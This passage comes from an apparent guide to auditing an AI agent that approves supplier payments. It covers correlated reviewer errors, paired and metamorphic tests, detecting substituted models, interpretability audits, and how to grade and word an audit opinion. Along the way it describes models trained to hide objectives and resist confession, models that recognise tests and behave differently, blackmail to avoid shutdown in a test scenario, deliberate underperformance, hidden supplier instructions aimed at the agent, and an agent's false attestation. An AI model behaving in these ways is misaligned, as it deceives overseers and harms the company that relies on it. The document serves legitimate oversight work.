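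*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction on a large scale. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers used these two accuracy rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. To get an interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, randomly varying the selection of papers and both rates.

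The study acknowledges that this assumes the same sensitivity and specificity across all 65,704 pairs. For the payables reviewers, the assumption fails if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. For example, changing 100 chairs to 900 tests only whether reviewers notice absurd quantities. It is better to plant the kinds of error found in earlier audits and report sensitivity separately for each.

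*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a reviewer's measured sensitivity and specificity can in principle be reused for other systems, as long as the reviewer performs equally well on them. The correction in the previous section, which compared a model's flags with the auditors' answers on 300 random approvals, avoids this assumption but requires new answers from the auditors every quarter.

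### AI models as reviewers

A second AI model could re-perform all 45,600 decisions for far less than people would cost. The auditor should hide the agent's answers from this model too. In a random sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen them first, but in 3% of the other cases.

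Models also have preferences unrelated to correctness. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (groups of related models from one developer) compare pairs of answers. Each family favoured its own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for quality, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to résumés written by people, even when the content was equally good. A model from the agent's own family may therefore find the agent's explanation unusually convincing, which is another reason to leave it out.

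The more serious problem is that the reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent. *Ghanem and Al-Bander* start from the chance that both of them miss an error. If the agent misses it with probability *a*, the reviewer misses it with probability *b*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

chance that both miss = *a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

If a reviewer and another check each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, 1% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, about 5% get past both. If the correlation is 1, they miss the same 10%, and the reviewer catches no additional errors.

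The same correlation determines how much a panel is worth. For *n* reviewers:

effective number of reviewers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.44 provide about as much information as two independent reviewers, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3. This is the same design effect that applies when sampling invoices.

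### A model of shared failure

Ghanem and Al-Bander connect correlation with the choice of reviewer by borrowing a method that engineers use for backup equipment. A pump and its backup may fail for separate reasons, but a flood can stop both. The "beta factor" is the share of failures that have such a common cause. For AI systems, the common cause could be a shared model, tools or safety filters.

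The researchers assume that the agent and the reviewer each miss 10% of errors, and they assign a beta factor to each kind of reviewer.

| Second reviewer | Assumed beta factor | Share of the agent's missed errors that it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Same model family and tools | 0.90 | 9.9% |
| Different version, with some shared tools or hosting | 0.70 | 29.0% |
| Different vendor's model and tools | 0.46 | 50.9% |
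| Models from several vendors plus a rule check | 0.05 | 85.9% |

If an agent misses 100 of 1,000 errors and the beta factor is 0.90, about 90 of those misses have a cause that also defeats a same-family reviewer. The reviewer catches nearly all of the other ten, or about 9.9% of the misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what its tools find, so the team reports about 5.9% of the errors the agent missed.

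That result covers the two kinds of fault such a reviewer can see in ordinary logs: a supplier's hidden instructions to the agent, and a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. The reviewer misses all the faults that can be detected only with a tamper-evident log.

The researchers calculated the 5.9% from values they chose rather than measuring it in a real audit. When they varied the beta factor from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting rate from 0.4 to 0.8, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The figure also doesn't estimate what internal audit achieves, because the model leaves out any checking that the auditors do themselves. An internal audit team that re-performs 299 approvals by hand could find far more than a second agent alone.

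Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the beta factor of 0.46 for another vendor's model from Kohli's finding that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones. The figure therefore has some connection to data, but those judges were labelling text, not auditing. The 0.05 figure comes from an industrial safety standard, which gives an expected range of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic equipment of diverse design.

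In this model, adding more same-family reviewers soon stops helping, because about 9% of all errors have a common cause that makes every reviewer miss them. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, objected that 9% is only the highest limit compatible with the correlation. Perhaps no error gets past every reviewer, and some are just harder to spot than others.

The two explanations give the same result for a pair of reviewers but different results for larger panels. If each of nine reviewers misses 10% of errors and the correlation between reviewers is about 0.44, the share of errors that all nine miss is 4.64% under the common-cause explanation and 0.94% under the alternative. A company would have to test at least three reviewers together to begin to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

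### How often models make the same mistakes

Measurements of real models support the general concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, so buying more accurate models may not prevent shared mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

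Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families on the sentence pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When the task was to choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.440 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly.

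The panel judged 72.0% of the sentence pairs correctly, while its best member alone judged 71.8% correctly. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges had been independent. An auditor who skips every invoice on which the AI reviewers all agree could therefore miss many errors.

Using different vendors made little difference. Two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. This fits poorly with Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, which has a large gap between same-family and different-vendor reviewers. The comparison isn't exact, because Kohli's same-family pairs were different models, whereas the lowest level in Ghanem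 and Al-Bander's model describes a reviewer with the same version, tools and instructions as the agent.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three vendors forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

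All these tests asked for either a choice among a few answers or a numerical forecast, and many of the models are now old. Correlations could well be different for invoices. People are not fully independent either. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges on the same kinds of question. A very good forgery may fool the agent, a second model and a tired auditor, even though they share no software.

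The payables company can measure the overlap for itself by giving the same planted errors to the reviewing model and to the agent, with the agent running in a copy of the system that can't make payments. Suppose each misses 20 of 200 errors. If their misses were unrelated, they would miss about two of the same errors. If they miss 12 of the same errors, the correlation between their misses is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56.

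The reviewer found 90% of the planted errors, but only eight of the 20 that the agent missed, or 40%. Every wrong approval in the real sample is an error that the agent missed, so 40% is the right sensitivity to use in the correction formula. If 2% of approvals are really wrong and the reviewer's specificity is 99%, the reviewer will flag about 1.8% of all approvals. An auditor who corrected that figure using a sensitivity of 90% would report an error rate of 0.9%, less than half the true rate.

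## Testing a model whose reasoning cannot be read

Suppose the payables auditor checks 299 approvals and finds that the agent got every one right. The agent may have compared each invoice with its order and delivery scan. Or it may have approved them because the suppliers' names appear often in the payment history. As long as the regular suppliers are honest, both methods give the same answers, so the sample can't show which one the agent used.

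The sample still supports a 1% limit on last quarter's error rate, whatever method the agent used. It is much weaker evidence about invoices unlike those in the sample. If a regular supplier starts billing for goods it never sent, an agent that relies on supplier names will approve those invoices too. The agent's written reasoning may leave out the real cause of a decision, so the auditor has to run experiments. Some only require sending invoices to a copy of the system, but others require the model's weights, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

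### Changing one fact at a time

In a paired test, the auditor runs the same case twice, changing a single fact between the runs. If the decisions differ consistently, that fact is very probably the cause.

Suppose an auditor wants to test whether an irrelevant note on an invoice changes an agent's payment decisions. The note reads "Family business since 1952", which has no bearing on whether the company owes the money. The auditor draws 200 invoices at random from the 2,400 that the agent held, because the company could lose money if such a note leads the agent to release them. A copy of the system that can't make payments then processes each invoice with and without the note.

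| | Held with the note | Approved with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Held without the note | 180 | 14 |
| Approved without the note | 2 | 4 |

The auditor ignores the 184 pairs in which the outcome stayed the same. If the note had no effect, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses have 65,536 possible sequences, of which 120 contain exactly 14 heads, 16 contain 15 and one contains 16. The chance of at least 14 changes towards approval is therefore 137 / 65,536, or 0.21%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives 0.42%. This calculation, called the exact McNemar test, gives good evidence here that the note influences the agent.

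The agent can also change its decision when the invoice is the same. To measure this, the auditor runs the 200 invoices a third time, again without the note. If five outcomes differ from the first run, three in one direction and two in the other, some of the 16 changes were probably ordinary variation. But ordinary variation is roughly balanced between the two directions, so it doesn't explain why 12 more invoices moved towards approval than away from it. If every supplier of a held invoice added the note, the agent might release about 6% more of them, or 144 in the quarter.

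The identical runs matter even more when the changes are balanced. If the note had changed eight outcomes in each direction, the exact test would not have detected an effect. But 16 changes, compared with five between the identical runs, would still suggest that the note makes the agent's decisions less stable.

Several details can spoil a paired test:

- The auditor needs a new run without the note, not the original decision. The agent originally held all 200 invoices, so any difference from that decision could only be an approval.
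- The copy must return to its starting state before each run. Otherwise the check for duplicates may hold the second version of an invoice because it has already seen the first.
- Running the two versions in random order prevents a change in the vendor's model from affecting only one of them.
- A second control version with a dull note of the same length shows whether the agent reacts to the content or to any extra text.

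If the auditor tests 20 notes and reports only the worst, a result with a 0.42% probability is less surprising. Multiplying that probability by 20 gives a cautious figure of 8.4%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The auditor should then retest that note on new invoices.

In a paired test, the auditor can also change a fact that should matter, which addresses the doubt about the 299 approvals more directly. The auditor copies 100 invoices for goods that the agent rightly approved and reduces the quantity in each copy's delivery scan. The agent should hold all the copies. If it still approves 35, it can't have given the scans proper weight in those cases, even though its original decisions were right.

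The auditor can use the same design to test management's claim that text from suppliers can't change the outcome, replacing the family history with an instruction to approve the invoice. If the outcome changes for none of 200 held invoices, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that this instruction would change the outcome for fewer than about 1.5% of the 2,400 held invoices, or 36. An instruction worded differently might change more.

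### Relations that must hold whatever the right answer is

Sometimes nobody knows whether the agent should have approved an invoice, but it's clear that two versions of the invoice should get the same decision. For example, reordering the lines shouldn't affect whether the company pays the invoice.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits the idea to Chen and describes it as a way to test programs when the correct output is unknown or too expensive to obtain. The tester runs the program on an input and on a transformed version of it, then checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) keeps the model's instructions fixed and transforms only the text it works on. For the payables agent,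 this means editing the invoice but not the agent's instructions.

| Change to the invoice | Expected relation |
|---|---|
| Put the lines in a different order | Same decision |
| Split one line for ten chairs into two lines for five | Same decision |
| Raise the amount above the order | An invoice the agent held must not become approved |
| Replace the bank account with one that isn't on file | The agent must hold the invoice |

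These tests need no reference answers, so software can run them on thousands of invoices while reviewers check the sample. *LLMORPH* (2026), a testing tool for language models, implements 36 of the 191 relations its developers collected.

A violation shows that at least one of the two decisions was wrong, but not which one. The auditor also has to subtract the violations that occur even when the input is identical. A clean result proves little if every relation requires the decision to stay the same, because an agent that approved everything would pass. Some relations should require the decision to change, as the bank account test does for approved invoices.

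The relations themselves can be wrong. In the survey's example, changing "good" to "excellent" in a film review should make no difference to a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. If the program gave a score from one to five, the change could reasonably raise it. Similarly, the order of an invoice's lines matters if one of them reads "10% discount on the items above". People should examine a few dozen violations before the auditor reports a rate.

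### Checking that production uses the tested model

These results apply only to the system the auditor tested. The company can hash the agent's instructions, settings and tools in the tested copy and in the gateway's production log, and the hashes should match exactly. It can't hash a rented model's weights, so it has to rely on the vendor's version label or look for differences in the model's answers.

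Some sellers appear to supply the wrong model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 connections they tested, 11 failed a check of the model's characteristic answers, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's service but only about 37% through the resellers.

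These figures come from three unofficial resellers, so they don't indicate how often a vendor substitutes its own models. The researchers caution that a match with another model supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it. Passing the check once also doesn't show that the service will use the same model later.

The simplest check, asking the model what it is, is unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models gave at most their family and developer, and usually claimed another identity when instructed to. Checking for identical answers doesn't work either. The researchers sent 100 requests to various services and to their own copies of the same models, with settings meant to remove randomness, and the outputs never matched exactly.

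Statistical comparisons work better when the models are very different. Cai and colleagues cite a classifier that told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. But when they used this approach to distinguish a model from a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, it did no better than guessing. Another test failed when only 20% of the answers came from a substitute model.

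*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, improves on this for models with public weights. It runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely each of the service's answers is under that model. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift this measure for all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual after adjusting for the shift. The method makes that adjustment and counts the outliers.

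With 200 requests, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits on any of 26 apparently honest services. When a substitute supplied 10% of the answers, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. In one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, the chance was zero even with 400 requests. This substitution is also likely in practice, because a vendor may keep an old version running after announcing a new one.

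This method needs the model's weights, so the payables company can't use it on a closed model. The company can more easily check whether the model has changed since the audit tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as comparing an initial reading with a later one, which doesn't require knowing which model produced either. Some vendors also return log probabilities, which show how likely each word was according to the probabilities the model assigned. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), changes in these can reveal as little as one step of further training, even when the vendor says the version is fixed.

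The auditor should take one reading before the paired tests, another afterwards and more during the quarter, using the company's ordinary connection each time. Stable readings would be good evidence against a large change in the model, but they wouldn't rule out a vendor that recognises the readings or substitutes another model for only a few requests.

### What LIME and SHAP compute

Vendors sometimes give auditors charts of the factors behind a decision. Many of these charts come from LIME or SHAP, two methods that work mainly by changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs.

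To explain one decision, LIME generates many altered versions of the case and records the model's answer to each. It then fits a simple formula to those answers, giving more weight to versions close to the original. For an approved invoice, it might delete different words and estimate how much each one contributed to the approval. The formula describes the model's behavior only on invoices similar to this one, and can be a poor approximation even for those.

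SHAP takes the difference between a model's output and a baseline and divides it among the inputs. Suppose a fraud model gives an ordinary invoice a score of 10. A new supplier alone raises the score to 20, a changed bank account alone raises it to 40, and both together raise it to 70. If the new supplier is counted first, it adds 10 and the changed account adds 50. If the changed account is counted first, each adds 30. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so it attributes 20 points to the new supplier and 40 to the changed account. With more inputs, software usually has to estimate these averages.

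These methods suit a fraud model with a few dozen inputs better than an agent that reads whole documents and calls tools. Even for the fraud model, they show which inputs affect the score but not whether it is sensible to use them.

Explanation methods that test a model on altered cases can also be misled, because those cases often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when a case looked artificial, so the explanations pointed to the harmless rule. *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the attack using COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, and looks for ways to foil it. A defence against this attack wouldn't necessarily stop others.

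Most vendors have little reason to build the deceptive model that the attack requires. But a paired test has the same weakness if the edited invoices look artificial, so the auditor should edit real invoices and keep the changes plausible. The auditor should use a vendor's chart, if at all, only to choose which facts to change in a paired test.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. The auditor can then use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one piece of information in the activations. For example, they could record activations for 500 invoices with hidden instructions and 500 without, train a probe to distinguish the two groups, and test it on new invoices.

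If a probe can detect hidden instructions from a model's activations, the activations contain information about those instructions, but the model may not use that information to make decisions. Researchers test this by removing or strengthening the relevant pattern in the activations and checking whether the decisions change. A probe also detects only what its designers chose to look for.

Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of simpler patterns, called features. Auditors who use them don't have to choose in advance which concepts to look for, but somebody still has to work out what each feature represents, and the label may be wrong.

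Researchers can test these methods on a model with a known fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the programs that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring programs favoured this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

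Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only ordinary access to the model and did not find it. This supports giving auditors more access, but the evidence comes from four teams and one model. The successful teams could also search the training data, so their success doesn't show how much they gained from examining the activations.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 versions of one model and trained the models not to confess. The investigator tried each set of tools 16 times on each model and then made ten guesses.

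At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts that used ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many text openings, which the tested model then continued outside its usual chat format. Two similar tools exceeded 50%. None of the three tools required access to activations, though a vendor's chat service may not allow their use.

Tools that used activations helped on some models but did worse than the best tools that didn't. In one case, the investigator detected a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by conversation, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two tools that didn't use activations. A tool meant to make the models more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have.

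Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The hardest group of models had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confession. For this group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a real model with an unintended fault. The investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor has neither advantage, so these success rates don't show how often an audit would raise a false alarm.

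Anthropic has since tried a different tool, the "Jacobian lens", on the model that Marks and colleagues built. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active, even if those words never appear in the model's output.

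At the start of its answers, the model with the hidden objective had "reward" and "bias" among its most active words, even for unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem. A model without the objective never did. Training had therefore left a trace that researchers could read, but they already knew the objective and which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge might not have recognized "reward" as significant in a list of 25 words.

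Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model. Well-practised behaviour may bypass the patterns it reads, and the lens may miss concepts that have no single word. They worked mainly on Anthropic's own models. Anthropic has released code for the method, so a company that runs a model with public weights could try it. The payables company can't, because it rents a closed model.

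### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for wider access. Auditors with black-box access see only a system's inputs and outputs, so they may miss failures that their questions don't trigger. White-box access, which includes the weights, lets them search more systematically for inputs that cause failures, examine activations, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

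The four-team exercise fits this argument. So does a study by Taylor and colleagues, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In *AuditBench*, tools that didn't use activations did best, but an auditor with the weights can use those tools too. The benchmark shows that current methods for reading activations often add little, not that auditors would do just as well without access.

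Auditors also have good reason to use evidence from behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under review. It works for any kind of model, and auditors can repeat a question as often as they like, which they can't do with a human decision-maker. If the supplier's note changes the model's decision on 14 invoices to approval, the company has a problem whatever is happening inside the model.

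The access auditors need therefore depends on the claim. Payables auditors can test without the weights whether line order affects decisions. They would need much more access to support a claim that the model has no hidden objective, and even with full access, nobody can currently establish such a claim reliably.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong, even if the model hasn't changed, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

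### When the model recognises a test

Many current models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real conversations and coding work. They scored the models with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each vendor's family did best.

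These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. The researchers treat them as an upper bound, assuming the models answered honestly. The choice of records also affected the results, because all the models judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more realistic than others. The public records may also differ from a company's own data, so the payables agent could find test invoices easier or harder to spot.

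Models can also represent internally whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that trained probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

Researchers disagree more about whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the mixed evidence. In one study, strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tests, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly. In a third, any effects on the answers of reasoning models with public weights were small.

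Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to intervene in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an e-mail assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. Without intervention, it didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then suppressed the patterns for about 30 words related to tests and fiction. With these suppressed, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

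This is strong evidence that recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour in that scenario. The 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in real use, because the runs covered only six versions of one contrived situation and suppressing the patterns may have had other effects. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

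The payables auditor can use real invoices, realistic dates and suppliers with a payment history to make the model less likely to recognize a test. To measure how well the model can still recognize tests, the auditor can show it a mixture of test and production invoices in a separate session and ask it to identify the tests. An AUROC near 0.5 would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the model might not answer honestly. A score of 0.85 would mean that the tests need more work.

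### Comparing tests with production

The auditor should then compare the test results with what the agent did in production, using records the agent couldn't alter. Suppose the agent must hold any invoice for goods that has no delivery scan. In the tests, it held 57 of 60 such invoices, or 95%. The warehouse's records and the database server's log show that 400 such invoices arrived during the quarter and the agent held only 312, or 78%. This difference is too large for chance to explain.

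The agent may have recognised the tests, the test invoices may have been easier, or the model may have changed. To find out, the auditor runs the 400 production invoices through the copy, with the orders and scans as they stood at the time.

| Share held in the copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 78% | The test invoices were easier than real ones |
| About 95% | The agent behaves differently in the copy, perhaps because it recognises a test or because the model has changed |

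If the share is about 95%, the version labels and the readings of the model's answers may help the auditor tell whether the model recognized the test or the model itself had changed. If they don't, the auditor should rely on the production figure, because the company bears the consequences of what happens in production.

Production records may contain no attempts at manipulation to compare with the tests. If the agent handles missing delivery scans the same way in tests and in production, that is modest evidence that it treats tests like ordinary work, but it might still recognise the more unusual invoices as tests.

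### What remains possible with a rented model

An auditor without the weights can still estimate how often the payables agent made mistakes last quarter, show whether particular facts affect its decisions, and put an upper bound on how often a given manipulation works. These conclusions apply only to the kinds of invoice and the version of the agent tested.

Failures in these tests are usually more informative than passes. If a hidden instruction gets a bad invoice approved in the copy, a supplier could probably do the same in production. The exception, which Li and colleagues raise as a possibility, is a model that behaves worse because it recognises that its actions have no real consequences. A pass may mean only that the auditor chose the wrong manipulation or that the model recognised the test.

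The auditor can't rule out a hidden objective, or a rule that the model follows only in situations nobody has tested. The vendor could examine the model's activations and share the results, but the auditor would have to treat them as a vendor document. Results from an independent specialist would not have that limitation. Limits at the bank would still cap the company's losses, whatever the agent's reasons for approving a payment.

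## Weighing the evidence and wording the opinion

By the end of fieldwork, the payables auditors have the bank's payment list, the gateway's log, a sample of re-performed approvals, some test results and the agent's own attestations. These differ greatly in strength, so the auditors have to work out which evidence each conclusion depends on before wording it.

### Tracing each conclusion to its records

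Auditors can check which records a sentence in the draft report depends on by listing the records behind it and crossing them out one at a time. If the sentence still holds without a record, it doesn't depend on that record. Suppose the auditors write that the company received the goods on invoice 31,207. The warehouse's scan establishes this, so the sentence still holds when they cross out the agent's log entry. If they write that the agent looked up the scan before approving the invoice, they need the database server's record of the query, because the scan shows only that the goods arrived.

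A conclusion that needs several records is only as reliable as the weakest of them. To show that a supplier overcharged, the auditors need both the invoice and the order as it stood at the time. A perfect copy of the invoice doesn't help if a buyer could have edited the order since then. When either of two records would be enough, the auditors can rely on the stronger one.

Auditors can also rate the evidence for each claim separately. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, Anthropic filled in a structured checklist. According to Gomez and colleagues, this let METR identify where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. Readers can then reject one rating without discarding the whole review.

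### When a self-report and an outside record disagree

Suppose the agent attested that every invoice it approved in the quarter matched a record of receipt, but the warehouse has no scan for 88 of them. The auditors should report the disagreement as a finding in itself, as well as correcting the figure, because management gave the board an assurance based on the attestation.

Auditors also have to check the outside record, which could be wrong or incomplete. The warehouse's list covers only the main warehouse. Suppose 61 of the 88 deliveries went straight to building sites, where a foreman signed a paper note. The company owed the money for those deliveries, but the agent's claim to have matched the invoices was still false, because it has no access to the paper notes. For the other 27 invoices, nobody can find either a scan or a note.

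The auditors can therefore report that the attestation was false for 88 invoices and that the agent doesn't reliably hold invoices without a scan. They should leave open whether the company received the goods on the 27 invoices. If one of those 27 had been in the random sample, they would have had to count it as an exception, but outside the sample they can mark it "unresolved".

Management will often press for a yes or a no, and auditors may be tempted to pass an unresolved claim because they found nothing wrong. Auditors can also call a claim unresolved to avoid an argument with management. To prevent both, auditors should state why each unresolved claim is unresolved, what record would settle it, and the name of the person who couldn't provide that record.

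### Grading the auditor as well as the evidence

Good records are of little use if the auditor has reasons to ignore them or uses tools that make the same mistakes as the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore give an audit three grades, each from 0 to 3. The evidence grade depends on who could have altered the records undetected. The other two cover who controls the auditor and which components the auditor's tools share with the system.

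| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's tools share with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model version, instructions, tools, safety filters and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Some tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider, with another vendor's model and tools |
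| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI components; fixed-rule checks that anyone can repeat, and a separate route to the data |

A person who re-performs a decision by hand shares no software with the agent, so the person counts as grade 3 in the last column for that check. If the auditors use an AI reviewer and either vendor won't disclose what its system is made of, the grade can't exceed 1. The disclosure should cover the components actually running, because components can ship switched off. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of them silently disabled.

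The control grades are rather coarse for internal audit. A chief audit executive whom only the board can remove gets a 1, the same grade as an engineer who checks the work of a colleague at the next desk.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The payables auditors get 1 for control because they work for the company. They get 3 for shared components because they re-perform the sample by hand from documents they obtained themselves. They get 1 for evidence because the warehouse's administrators could change a scan without anyone noticing. Their overall grade is therefore 1.

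### The case for the lowest grade

Someone can get an undeserved good opinion by defeating only one of the three protections. An auditor under management's control may sign an opinion that the evidence doesn't support. An auditor whose tools share the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and altered records can support a false account. If a regulator appointed an auditor who then ran the agent's own model on the agent's own account of itself, the grades would be 3, 0 and 0. Averaging them would give a grade of 1 to an audit that could hardly find anything.

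This argument is strongest for fraud, where somebody looks for the weak point, and weaker for innocent mistakes, which aren't aimed at the area with the auditor's worst grade. It also assumes that a 2 for control is worth about as much as a 2 for evidence, but nobody has calibrated the scales against each other. If the researchers split one level of the control scale into two, some overall grades would change even though the audits had not.

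Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 combinations of grades, using their model of shared failure, which they built from assumed values. They compared the rule with other ways of combining the grades, including an average and a product. For each combination, they calculated how often an audit would find and report the kind of fault it handles worst.

The product ranked the audits slightly better than the lowest grade did, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The average scored 0.68, but it overstated the audits' assurance in 92.2% of combinations. The lowest grade overstated it in 26.6% and the product in 15.6%, though the product more often understated it. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read, which is a fair reason, since a board can't learn much from a product of 6.

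Their model also shows how much information the overall grade can leave out. They suggest a minimum grade of 2 in each of the three parts for high-risk systems. An in-house team that uses other vendors' models, a rule check and attested records has grades of 1, 3 and 3, so it doesn't meet the minimum. But in the model it reports 51.6% of the faults it handles worst, compared with 45.8% for an audit that just meets the minimum. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family reports only 8.9%, even with tamper-evident records.

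The in-house team comes out ahead only if several vendors' models rarely share a blind spot. If they share them as often as the judges in Kohli's panel appeared to, the team's figure falls to 30.6% and the audit that meets the minimum does better. None of these figures comes from a real audit.

Auditors should therefore publish all three grades, not just the lowest. Suppose the payables company adds the warehouse's scans to its tamper-evident log, which raises the evidence grade from 1 to 2. The overall grade stays at 1 because the control grade is still 1, but the model's worst-case figure rises from zero to 51.6%. A board that saw only the overall grade might conclude that the company had wasted its money.

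Someone other than the auditors should also check the grades. Certisyn gave its own records a 2 for control, and Ghanem and Al-Bander treat that grade as a self-report.

### Three sample opinions

An opinion should make clear exactly what the auditors are vouching for. The invented opinions below concern a quarter in which the gateway recorded the agent's traffic, including the vendor's version label. The board had asked whether fewer than 2% of approvals were wrong, and management had claimed that no payment bypasses the agent and that suppliers' text can't change its decisions.

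> The claim is supported. Internal audit concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.25% of the 45,600 approvals in the gateway's log for 1 April to 30 June were wrong, which is below the board's limit of 2%. Every answer the gateway recorded carried the vendor's label "version 4.2". The auditors re-performed 299 randomly chosen approvals and found none wrong. They could not establish whether the company received the goods on 27 approved invoices outside the sample. They did not test later versions, or whether the agent would notice a regular supplier billing for goods it never sent.

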